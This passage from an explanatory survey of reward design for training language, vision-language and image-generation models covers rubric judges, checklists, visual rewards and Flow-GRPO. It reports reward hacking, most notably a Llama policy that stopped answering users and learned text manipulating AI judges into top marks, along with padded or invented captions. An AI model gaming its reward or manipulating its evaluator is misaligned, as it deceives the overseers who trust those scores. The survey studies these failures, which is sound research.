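| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
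| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit | Important | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the lower dose | Important | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Notes that the deficit means severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Avoids overlooking the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
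| **Reward** | | **5.3 in total** | **2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38** | **2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49** |

Reply A recommends about five times the reference dose and still scores 0.38, not much less than the safer reply. If the other rollouts in its group all score 0.2, its advantage is positive and training makes the model more likely to recommend the dangerous dose. Under the instructions for writing the rubrics, an answer that fails an essential criterion is invalid. A weighted sum doesn't enforce that, because points for arithmetic can offset a harmful recommendation.

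The alternative is to give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one mark from 1 to 10. The judge can then lower reply A's mark by any amount, though it is harder to see what led to a given mark. This version did best overall in the experiments.

Another problem with yes-or-no criteria is that some don't apply to every attempt. The judge in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), which grades the behaviour of AI agents, therefore has a third verdict for criteria that don't apply. If it finds a violation, it must quote the offending action word for word. Its instructions also tell it not to guess whether the whole attempt succeeded, presumably because information about the outcome would make its grades for individual steps more lenient.

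### Do rubrics train better policies?

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Policies trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than those trained with a judge that gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

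A smaller experiment, with 1,000 HealthBench prompts held out for testing, shows where the improvement comes from. When the judge gave each answer a plain mark, the trained model scored 23.9%. Having the judge compare each answer with a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%. A rubric written from the reference answer gave 35.9%, and one written by physicians gave 34.8%. A rubric that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer gave 32.0%. Gunjal and colleagues call this significantly better than 31.7%, which overstates a gap of 0.3 points. The result is still useful because this rubric did about as well as a reference answer without needing one.

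The weights seem to matter less than expected. Removing the category labels from the complete rubrics raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, also did worse than rubrics made for each prompt. In a separate comparison, rubrics helped the weakest judge most. Policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without, while rubrics made almost no difference with a 14-billion-parameter judge (25.0% and 24.9%).

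GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the main HealthBench test, so a policy that had only learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly would do well in both. The GPQA gain is smaller but easier to trust, because those questions have an answer key.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests a similar idea on everyday requests. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations. For each one, small models wrote answers of varying quality, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model listed the ways such answers could fail. The same Qwen model then graded new answers from 0 to 100 on each item in the list. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a text contains a given word, the researchers averaged the program's result with the model's score. They sampled two answers per prompt, kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed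 most on at least one item, and trained on these with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs without new rollouts.

The table compares this with other ways of choosing the better answer in each pair. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions. The FollowBench column gives the share of answers that met every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general helpfulness.

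| Source of the preference | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

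The last two rows give the fairest comparison, since both use the same 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. Training on its preferences improved the policy on all five benchmarks when it had a checklist, but made the policy worse on every benchmark except possibly one when it didn't. The programs account for only part of this difference, because a checklist without them still led to a score of 73.8 on FollowBench. The title is too strong, though, because the Skywork reward model did better on both tests of general helpfulness, and by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

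An example in the paper shows why the checklist helps. When the task was to translate a greeting into Spanish, the plain judge gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a jumble of words from several languages. The judge with a checklist gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. The program, which only tested for Spanish, passed both.

Grading took 92 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with about three for training, because the judge scored every item 25 times to reduce noise. Scoring each item five times cut the grading time to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit. In the first trials, some policies wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself, an early sign of reward hacking. The developers added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

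### When the policy learns to please the judge

These experiments were not a hard test of the judge. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so the judge never scores new answers from the policy during training, and Gunjal and colleagues stopped training after 300 steps. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, trained their policies for up to 1,200 steps and read the answers they produced.

Their design follows the over-optimization experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a strong model in place of human raters. The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these learned to output a score straight away. Others learned to reason first, by imitating the written reasoning of the gold-standard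 judge. The reasoning judges then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold-standard score and $\hat{s}$ the smaller judge's score. A judge that is three points off gets 0.89, and one that gives no valid score gets −1.

The judges then supplied the reward for three policies, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training used GRPO on about 117,000 prompts. With a reasoning judge, a full run took around 120 hours and needed as many processors for the judge as for the policy.

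Policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed the familiar pattern of reward hacking. Most eventually received the top score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold-standard score rose and then fell. Neither a bigger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the hacking, though the bigger judge raised the gold-standard score's peak and delayed its fall.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold-standard score kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then very fast. This was a success by the experiment's own measure.

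The team then read about 100 of the outputs and found that the Llama policy had stopped doing what users asked. Instead, it consistently produced text that manipulated the judge into giving high marks. The gold-standard judge's instructions already contained a rule against this, because the team had seen attempts at it in earlier trials. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular trick, but gpt-oss-120b still gave high marks to outputs that used it.

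The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy won 89.6% of the time, more often than DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), but it won only 39.1% on the section with hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% scored by OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model. The two Qwen policies did not reach comparable scores on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

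In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a falling gold score revealed the problem. In this experiment, the gold score and a popular benchmark both showed a large improvement, and the problem became clear only from reading the answers. Reasoning made the judges harder for a policy to exploit in ways that the gold standard would detect. But because the judges had learned to copy the gold standard's reasoning, their reasoning may also have helped pass on its weaknesses. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without copying, led to ordinary reward hacking and low gold scores.

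Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on short, medium and long reasoning, averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens per verdict. Policies also generally scored higher under the gold standard when their judge reasoned for longer, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the policy did the task.

All of this evidence comes from tests with one gold standard and policies of at most 8 billion parameters. A stronger judge might detect the trick, but a stronger policy might also find a better one.

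### Why a good benchmark score is not enough

A judge's agreement with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted how well it worked in training, as with the cheap judges that Plesner and colleagues tested. The scores below measure this agreement, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Gold-standard score of its policies late in training |
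|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning without copying | 86.0 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement used rubrics from the gold standard, but policies trained with it still hacked it. Policies trained with the lowest-agreement judge got high gold scores. Agreement alone (the middle column) would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing among these judges.

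A flaw too rare to noticeably affect a judge's benchmark score can still dominate training. Suppose a certain kind of answer fools the judge, and the policy writes it once in a thousand attempts. On a benchmark with similar answers, the flaw would lower the judge's accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. In training with groups of eight answers, roughly one group in 125 contains such an answer. That answer gets the top reward, so the policy writes its kind a little more often, and after enough steps it may write little else, while the judge's benchmark score stays the same.

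Benchmarks may also be easier than the judging that training requires. Many of their pairs contain one clearly better answer, whereas a judge in training has to rank several attempts by the same policy, which can be very similar. The checklist experiments also suggest that a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee better training. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the right answer, the Skywork model scored 98.1% for reasoning and 89.9% for difficult chat, compared with 88.5% and 80.7% for the checklist judge. Yet training with Skywork made the policy worse at following instructions on IFEval and FollowBench, while training with the checklists made it better.

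### Using several rubrics, and testing them first

Liu and colleagues suggest using several judges or prompts and updating the rubrics during training. Some developers already do part of this. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained on open-ended writing with a self-critique reward, meaning that the model itself graded answers against a rubric. In Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), similar judges, called generative reward models, also grade coding, web search and finished products such as documents. They supplement verified rewards by assessing qualities that a program would miss, including helpfulness, the right level of detail and appearance. The team uses several alternative rubrics, suited to different kinds of task, to discourage reward hacking.

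Using several rubrics should stop tricks that depend on the wording of one. It is less clear that it would stop the trick Liu and colleagues found, which still worked after changes to the judge's instructions and even with a different judge. A single model also has the same blind spots whichever rubric it applies. If the judge is also the policy, as in self-critique, the policy may be especially likely to make mistakes that it can't detect when judging.

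*Reward Engine* treats the reward more like software. It tests the reward on counterexamples before training or selection begins, checks every repair against all the cases collected, and then freezes the reward while it is in use. This makes sense for known tricks, but a policy may discover a new one only after hundreds of steps, when the reward is already frozen.

### Training the judge on the policy's answers

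If judges fail on answers unlike those they were trained on, one response is to train them on the policy's own answers. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* with a method called RLLM. They first train a language model to judge the policy's answers, rewarding it for verdicts they can verify. The judge then compares several rollouts at once, and its verdicts become the policy's reward.

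Aggarwal and colleagues report that RLLM did better than both ordinary reward models and rule-based checkers on mathematics and physics, and also improved instruction following. A judge trained on the policy's own answers was more useful than one trained on other models' answers. It also beat larger models that were only prompted to judge, including gpt-oss-120b.

Rule-based checkers struggle with mathematical answers such as matrices and piecewise functions, because the same object can be written in many ways. People reviewed 168 cases in which a popular checker, math-verify, disagreed with OpenAI's o3, and they judged o3 correct in 94% of them.

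The case is weaker for open-ended requests, because the judge learns from tasks with known correct verdicts and developers have to hope that the skill carries over to tasks without them. They could instead label the policy's open-ended answers with a stronger model, but then the judge would learn that model's errors. If Liu and colleagues had asked gpt-oss-120b to label the Llama policy's manipulative outputs, it would have rated those outputs highly. Training the judge on the policy's answers helps only if the labels come from a source that the policy can't fool.

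### Choosing a reward for each prompt

Another way to limit the damage is to use an AI judge only where nothing better exists. In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent chooses the reward for each prompt. The agent starts with one general reward model. If that doesn't suit the prompt, it either searches Hugging Face, the public model repository, for a specialized reward model or writes a program to check the answer. New tools must pass a test before the agent adds them to its collection. For example, the agent might score a mathematics answer by comparing it with the answer key, and a translation by measuring its overlap with a reference text.

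Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat. RLAR raised Llama's average benchmark score from 37.8 to 41.7. The score reached 39.9 with GPT-5 as the judge for every task, and fell to 23.5 with a single Skywork reward model. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, the Skywork reward lowered accuracy from 60.5% to 11.3%, while RLAR raised it to 73.6%. RLAR also used about 80% fewer paid tokens than the GPT-5 judge and 75% fewer GPU hours.

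Feng and colleagues report an average gain of 61.9% for Qwen, which is less impressive than it sounds. The resulting score is about 47, only slightly above the 45.9 reached with the GPT-5 judge. The untrained Qwen model also scored only 32% on GSM8K, and training with three of the reward models lowered that to zero. A competent model doesn't fail every grade-school problem, so the automatic check probably couldn't parse many of the answers. If so, part of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format.

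RLAR makes the least difference on tasks where no program can help judge the answers. For chat, it still relies on an existing reward model, including any faults it has. Llama's chat score fell from 69.0 to 67.0 with RLAR and rose to 71.3 with the GPT-5 judge. GPT-5 also graded the chat test, so the higher score could reflect better answers or just the kind of answers GPT-5 tends to rate highly.

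## How are a model's readings of images rewarded?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. An encoder turns the image into visual tokens, which the language model processes alongside the prompt's text. Because the output is text, GRPO, verifiers and AI judges work much as they do for text-only models. For example, when the model is asked which bar in a chart is tallest, a program can compare its answer with an answer key.

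Answers about images are often nearly right. A box around a dog may be a few pixels too wide, or a count of a crowd may be off by two. A right-or-wrong reward gives these the same score as complete failures, so the policy would learn nothing from a group of eight near misses. For Kimi K2.5, Kimi Team therefore designed graded rewards for several kinds of visual task.

### Boxes, outlines, text and counts

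The usual measure for a box is intersection over union (IoU),

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

which is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Suppose the correct box is a square with sides of 10, and the model draws a square of the same size 5 units too far to the right. The overlap is 5 × 10 = 50, the union is 100 + 100 − 50 = 150, and the IoU is 0.33. A shift of only 2 units gives 80/120, or 0.67. If the boxes don't touch, the IoU is 0 whether the gap is one pixel or half the picture, so this reward only helps once the model finds roughly the right place.

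When an image contains several objects to locate, Kimi Team score the model's boxes with a soft version of F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of what the model marked is right) and recall (how much of what it should have marked it found). "Soft" means that a box earns partial credit according to its IoU. For example, if a picture shows two dogs and the model's two boxes have IoUs of 0.8 and 0.6, precision and recall are both 1.4/2, and F1 is 0.7. If the model adds a third box around nothing, precision drops to 1.4/3 and F1 to 0.56, which discourages the model from scattering boxes over the picture.

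If the task is to mark points, a program finds the best pairing of predicted and true points, then gives credit that falls with distance along a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 10 pixels, a point 10 pixels off would earn 0.61 and one 30 pixels off 0.01. If the model outlines an object with a polygon, the program fills in the polygon to get a mask of pixels and computes the mask's IoU with the correct one. For counts, the reward depends on the absolute error, so 11 earns more than 9 when the picture shows 12 people.

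For text recognition, Kimi Team use edit distance scaled by length. Edit distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's reading into the correct text. The resulting partial credit can be too generous. A model that reads "invoice 4071" as "invoice 4011" gets one of twelve characters wrong and would earn about 0.92, although the error makes the invoice number useless.

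Programs can also generate visual tasks along with checks for the answers. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) offer 179 such environments in *Gym-V*, including mazes, Sudoku and chess. They favour tasks with many valid solutions, so that the reward doesn't depend on one narrow answer format.

### Right answers without the image

A reward for the final answer is the same however the model reached it. If a model is asked the colour of a banana in a photograph, "yellow" will usually be correct even if the model ignores the photograph. Multiple-choice questions are even easier to exploit. With four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so about 90% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one lucky guess. GRPO then reinforces every token in the lucky rollout, including any description of things that aren't in the picture.

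Kimi Team saw a version of this problem before they began reinforcement learning on images. Kimi K2.5 had learned to reason and use tools from text-only examples, and it sometimes ignored the image it was given. To correct this, they chose tasks that are hard to solve without the image: locating and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and solving science problems filtered to require the picture.

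Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *See First, Answer Later*, changed the reward instead. In their method, visual evidence pre-alignment (VEPA), the policy doesn't answer the question at all. It writes a description of whatever in the image bears on the question, and a frozen text-only model, the "blind reader", tries to answer from the description alone. The reward is

$$R = s \cdot h \cdot \gamma$$

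where $s$ is 1 if the blind reader gets the right answer, $h$ is 0 if it reports that the description gives the answer away, and $\gamma$ is a factor of at most 1 that penalizes repetition. Take a chart and the question of which year had the highest sales. "2019: 40, 2020: 55, 2021: 48" would earn the full reward, while "the answer is 2020" should earn nothing.

The reward tests whether a description is sufficient to reach the right answer, not whether it is true, so a policy that guessed 2020 and made up three numbers to fit would also get the full reward. Liu and colleagues reduce the chance of this by preferring training questions that a model can't reliably answer without the picture.

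They inserted VEPA before ordinary supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2-VL-2B and compared the result with fine-tuning alone. Across five choices of fine-tuning data, the average over six benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 3.8 points. In the best case, the score on ChartQA (questions about charts) rose from 51.9% to 59.0% even though the fine-tuning data contained no charts. However, the VEPA stage itself had trained on ChartQA questions. The rise from 59.7% to 66.6% on A-OKVQA is better evidence of a transferable skill, because VEPA had not used that benchmark's questions.

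A test with damaged images supports the claim that the VEPA policy relied more on what was in the picture. When Liu and colleagues added partial noise to the charts, the model trained with fine-tuning alone kept 75% of its accuracy and the VEPA model kept 68%, so they answered about 39% and 40% of the questions correctly, respectively. VEPA's 7-point advantage on clean charts thus shrank to about one point, as one would expect if most of it came from reading the charts. On GQA, a broader set of questions about images, the two models lost accuracy at nearly the same rate.

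### Does training improve seeing or reasoning?

A model's score on visual mathematics could rise because it reads diagrams better, or only because it does better mathematics. Some evidence suggests that reading images is the harder skill to train. In the Gym-V experiments, Meng and colleagues found that adding a text caption to the image improved learning in every environment they tested, and that captions and game rules mattered more than the choice of training algorithm.

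Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, tried to separate the possibilities. They call their approach "Frankenstein-style" because they take models apart and stitch together layers from different stages of training. They use three measures:

- **Vision:** the share of general questions that the model gets right with the image but wrong with a black rectangle in its place.
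- **Link between vision and reasoning:** the share of mathematics questions that it gets right both with the image and with a black rectangle plus a written description of the image.
- **Reasoning:** the share of text-only mathematics problems that it gets right.

They applied these to three published training recipes, all based on Qwen models. Each cell shows the score after supervised fine-tuning, followed by the score after reinforcement learning.

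| Recipe | Vision | Link | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 | 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 | 60 → 62 |
| ReVisual-R1 | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 | 81 → 88 |

Only the link score improved in all three. Reasoning improved in two, and vision in one. The drops in vision are hard to interpret because the vision score also falls if a model gets better at answering without the picture. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with the image, and 35 of those also with the black rectangle, for a score of 45. If training raises the 35 to 40 and changes nothing else, the score falls to 40 although the model's vision is no worse. Similarly, better mathematics alone could raise the link score, though for OpenMMReasoner the link score rose by 6 points while reasoning stayed the same.

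Li and colleagues also found that after reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning tokens attended more to the visual tokens, mainly in the middle and late layers. When they transplanted those layers into the fine-tuned models, the link score rose by 3 to 5 points and the reasoning score by 1 to 4. But another set of their runs doesn't support their claim that changes to these layers are necessary for the gains. Full training raised the reasoning score from 26 to 34, while training reached 34 with the late layers frozen and 38 with the middle layers frozen.

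In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether better perception or better reasoning would fix a model's mistakes. To test perception, they had a stronger model describe the image without seeing the question, then had the original model try again with that description. To test reasoning, they had the original model write the description and the stronger model answer from it. The share of mistakes fixed is the perceptual headroom in the first test and the reasoning headroom in the second. They used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna as the stronger models and tested four models on 17 benchmarks.

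Averaged over the benchmarks, better descriptions fixed between 43% and 48% of the mistakes, and better reasoning fixed between 33% and 43%. Some mistakes could be fixed either way. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics with pictures, Qwen3-VL-2B had a perceptual headroom of 24% and a reasoning headroom of only 9%, so the benchmark largely tested perception, although it is meant to test reasoning. On MMMU, which has university-level questions, the perceptual headroom was 41% and the reasoning headroom was 64%.

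These percentages are rough. The perception test gave a model up to four new attempts at each question, because it could use each of two descriptions with or without the image. Some multiple-choice answers will be correct by luck. Yang and colleagues also used only 200 questions per benchmark. Qwen3-VL-4B gets about 92% of ScienceQA right, which would leave fewer than 20 mistakes to analyse.

Their main finding is that reinforcement learning helped less on benchmarks where perception had more room to improve, and more where reasoning errors made up a larger share of the fixable mistakes. The trend held for two algorithms and two model sizes, but it is a correlation across benchmarks and doesn't predict the result on any one of them. Yang and colleagues cite controlled studies, including *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), that also found reasoning easier to improve than perception. But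 Li and colleagues mention a 2025 result by Song and colleagues in which reinforcement learning improved the image encoder more than supervised fine-tuning did.

Yang and colleagues trace the imbalance to the way a reward reaches the model. It changes the probabilities of output tokens, and only through them the attention that the model pays to parts of the image. Their method, group-relative attention distillation (GRAD), adds a term that acts on attention directly. Within each group, it takes the rollout with the highest reward and pulls the visual attention of the below-average rollouts towards it:

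$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRAD}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \max(-A_i, 0)\; D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(\bar p_i \,\|\, \hat p\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of below-average rollouts, $\bar p_i$ is rollout $i$'s attention distribution over the image, $\hat p$ is that of the best rollout in its group, and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. The term pulls worse rollouts more strongly toward the best rollout's attention distribution.

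The table gives results for the 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. PerceptionBench tests perception of fine visual detail, VisNumBench tests judgments of number and size, and MATH-Vision has mathematics problems with diagrams. Vision-SR1 is an earlier method that adds a reward for perception.

| Training | PerceptionBench (2B / 4B) | VisNumBench (2B / 4B) | MATH-Vision (2B / 4B) | Average of seven (2B / 4B) |
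|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 / 24.8 | 35.1 / 49.7 | 13.5 / 30.3 | 44.0 / 54.6 |
| GRPO, answer reward | 21.3 / 25.7 | 35.3 / 52.1 | 18.1 / 37.1 | 46.5 / 57.0 |
| Vision-SR1 | 23.7 / 29.1 | 41.1 / 53.7 | 20.7 / 38.2 | 47.9 / 58.2 |
| GRAD | 24.4 / 27.9 | 40.8 / 55.0 | 21.1 / 40.5 | 49.4 / 59.5 |

The GRPO row shows the imbalance. MATH-Vision scores rose by 4.6 and 6.8 points at the two model sizes, while PerceptionBench scores fell by 1.4 and rose by 0.9. GRAD has the best averages, but Vision-SR1 beat it on PerceptionBench at the larger size, so an ordinary reward can evidently improve perception too. Yang and colleagues used only one random seed, so differences of about a point may not hold with another.

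GRAD also assumes that the best rollout attended to the right part of the image. If that rollout's answer was correct only by chance, training still pushes the other rollouts to match its attention, which may have been on the wrong part.

### Rewards against invented objects

Vision-language models often describe things that aren't in an image. In 2023 Sun and colleagues applied RLHF to this problem. People compared two answers about an image and picked the one with more invented details. The reward model trained on their choices was also given known facts about the image, such as captions, which made it harder to exploit. But the reward was a single score for the whole answer, so it couldn't show which part was invented.

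Later methods check an answer piece by piece. FeedQuill (2025) splits a caption into atomic assertions, such as "the dog is brown", and uses trained reward models to score whether the image supports each assertion and how much of a reference caption the assertions cover. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) keeps this structure but replaces the trained reward models with general-purpose AI judges. To discourage invented details, its reward includes precision, the share of a caption's assertions that a judge can confirm from the image. If a caption makes ten assertions and the judge confirms seven, precision is 0.7.

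A model can avoid false statements by saying very little. When Ye and colleagues removed all length controls, captions shrank by 38%, and the model's DCScore, which measures both correctness and completeness, fell from 43.3 before training to 39.0. An upper limit on length didn't help, but a lower limit of half the reference caption's length largely solved the problem.

Rewards for visual evidence may also lead a model to make up fewer details, but the measured effect is small. POPE is a test of whether particular objects are in a picture. A reader that couldn't see the pictures answered 79.3% of its questions correctly using VEPA's descriptions, compared with 78.1% using the untrained model's. VEPA's descriptions were also about a fifth shorter, so the model hadn't simply listed more objects.

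### Captions that are correct, complete and readable

A caption can be accurate but leave out most of the picture, or cover everything in an unreadable list, so Ye and colleagues combine precision with two other rewards. Recall is the share of facts in a reference caption by GPT-5-mini that the new caption covers. The linguistic score averages a language model's ratings of clarity, fluency and coherence, but drops to zero if the caption is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference.

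Precision has a second condition, called pointability. An assertion counts only if it refers to something a person could point to in the image. Without this rule, the policy learned to pad its captions with remarks about mood and composition. One description of three stone blocks praised their "sense of balance and harmony" and called the image a testament to the natural world.

The table shows how Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored when Ye and colleagues removed one part of the reward at a time. CaptionQA measures how well a text-only model can answer questions from the caption, and CapArena compares captions in pairs for overall quality. Higher is better for all three scores.

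| Reward used in training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Full reward | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Without precision | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| Without recall | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| Without linguistic score | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| Without pointability | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |

When training left out precision, captions stayed pleasant to read but became less accurate than before training. When it left out the linguistic score, captions were more informative as measured by DCScore and CaptionQA, but they were nearly three times their original length and their CapArena score collapsed. A developer who looked only at the first two measures would have chosen that version.

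The recall reward seems to contribute little. Removing it lowered the CapArena score by 7 points, but what appears to be the same full configuration scores −12.0 in one of the paper's comparisons and −19.0 in another, so the drop may be noise. How the rewards were combined mattered far more. When Ye and colleagues added the three rewards together before normalizing, instead of normalizing each separately, the trained policy did worse than the untrained model on all three benchmarks.

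CapRL (2025) rewards only the accuracy of a text-only model that answers questions from the caption. This is much like VEPA's blind reader, but without a specific question to keep the description short. Starting from the same 3-billion-parameter model, CapRL scored 82.6 on CaptionQA, compared with 75.0 for Ye and colleagues' main version. But its captions were three times as long as the original model's, and its CapArena score fell from −34.0 to −50.6, whereas the balanced reward raised the original model's score to −3.8. CapRL's long captions might suit a search index, but probably not a person who wants to know what is in a photograph.

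The balanced reward did little harm to other visual skills. The model averaged 72.6 over ten general vision benchmarks before training and 72.7 after, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the same captions lowered the average to 69.8. The pointability rule gives no credit for sensible inferences, a limitation that Ye and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a caption that says the people at the kerb are waiting for a bus may be right and useful, but the image shows only people standing there.

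## How are the images a model makes rewarded?

An image generator takes a text prompt, sometimes with a picture to alter, and produces a new picture. A prompt such as "three red apples on a blue plate" has no single correct result to compare the picture against. A program can check some facts about the picture, and developers score the rest with models trained on human choices or with vision-language judges.

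### Turning a picture into a number

GenEval, a benchmark often used to test image generators, runs an object detector on the picture and compares the objects found with the prompt. If the prompt asks for three red apples on a blue plate, the detector has to find three red apples and a blue plate. The same check can serve as a reward, but a picture with the apples stuck to the wall beside the plate might well pass it. So might a picture with a shape that the detector classifies as an apple but a person wouldn't.

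When a prompt asks for text inside a picture, a text-recognition program reads the generated image. The reward can be based on the edit distance between the requested text and the program's output, as it is when a model is trained to read text. If the prompt asks for a shop sign with the word BAKERY and the program reads BAKFRY, one of the six letters is wrong and the reward is 0.83, regardless of how the rest of the image looks.

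ImageReward, PickScore and HPS, all from 2023, are reward models trained on people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt. PickScore and HPS start from CLIP, a model that turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, which are similar when the picture matches the caption. Training on human choices adjusts CLIP so that the similarity also reflects what people like. ImageReward used about 137,000 comparisons, while HPSv3, a 2025 successor to HPS built on a vision-language model, used over a million.

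These scores seem to become less reliable over time. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) compares them with newer judges. HPSv3 agrees with people on 76.9% of the test pairs from its own dataset, about the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (76.6%). On Multimodal RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, HPSv3 gets only 60.2%, compared with 75.1% for Gemini, and ImageReward gets 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is probably because newer generators make different mistakes from those in the older training data.

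A vision-language judge reads the prompt and grades the picture, much as a language model grades text. Written criteria help here too. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, a model explains why people preferred one picture in each of a few labelled pairs. A second step discards explanations that don't reproduce the human choice, and the rest become one rubric. Giving this rubric to three judges raised their accuracy by 1.7 to 6.3 points across four benchmarks, without any training.

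### Rewarding a picture made in many steps

Most image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. Only the finished picture is worth scoring, but reinforcement learning has to change the steps that led to it, which requires the probability of each step. Many current generators use flow matching, in which the starting noise completely determines the picture, so no step has a probability that training could raise or lower.

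Flow-GRPO (2025) gets around this by adding a little fresh noise at every step, which makes each step a random draw with a known probability. The update then uses the ratio

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, h)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, h)}$$

where $h$ is the prompt, $x_t$ is the picture with $t$ steps still to go, and $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ are the policy now and at the time it made the picture. The rest is ordinary GRPO. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, generated 12 pictures per prompt in 20 steps each, so 12 scores had to guide 240 steps.

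Flow-GRPO gives every step in generating an image the same advantage, although early steps mostly settle the layout and late ones the fine detail. This equal credit makes training less effective. When Luo and colleagues kept the same reward but switched to TempFlow-GRPO, which gives steps different weights, the trained model's score on GEdit-Bench, a ten-point test of image editing, rose from 6.68 to 7.21. That gain of 0.53 is larger than the 0.40 that Flow-GRPO had added to the untrained model's score.

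*Auto-Rubric as Reward* uses a simpler scheme. The policy makes two pictures and the judge picks one. Every step in generating the winner gets a fixed positive advantage, and every step in generating the loser gets a fixed negative one. Training the generator FLUX.1-dev this way raised its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.80. The result is fairly convincing because GenEval's object detector was not part of the reward.

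### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

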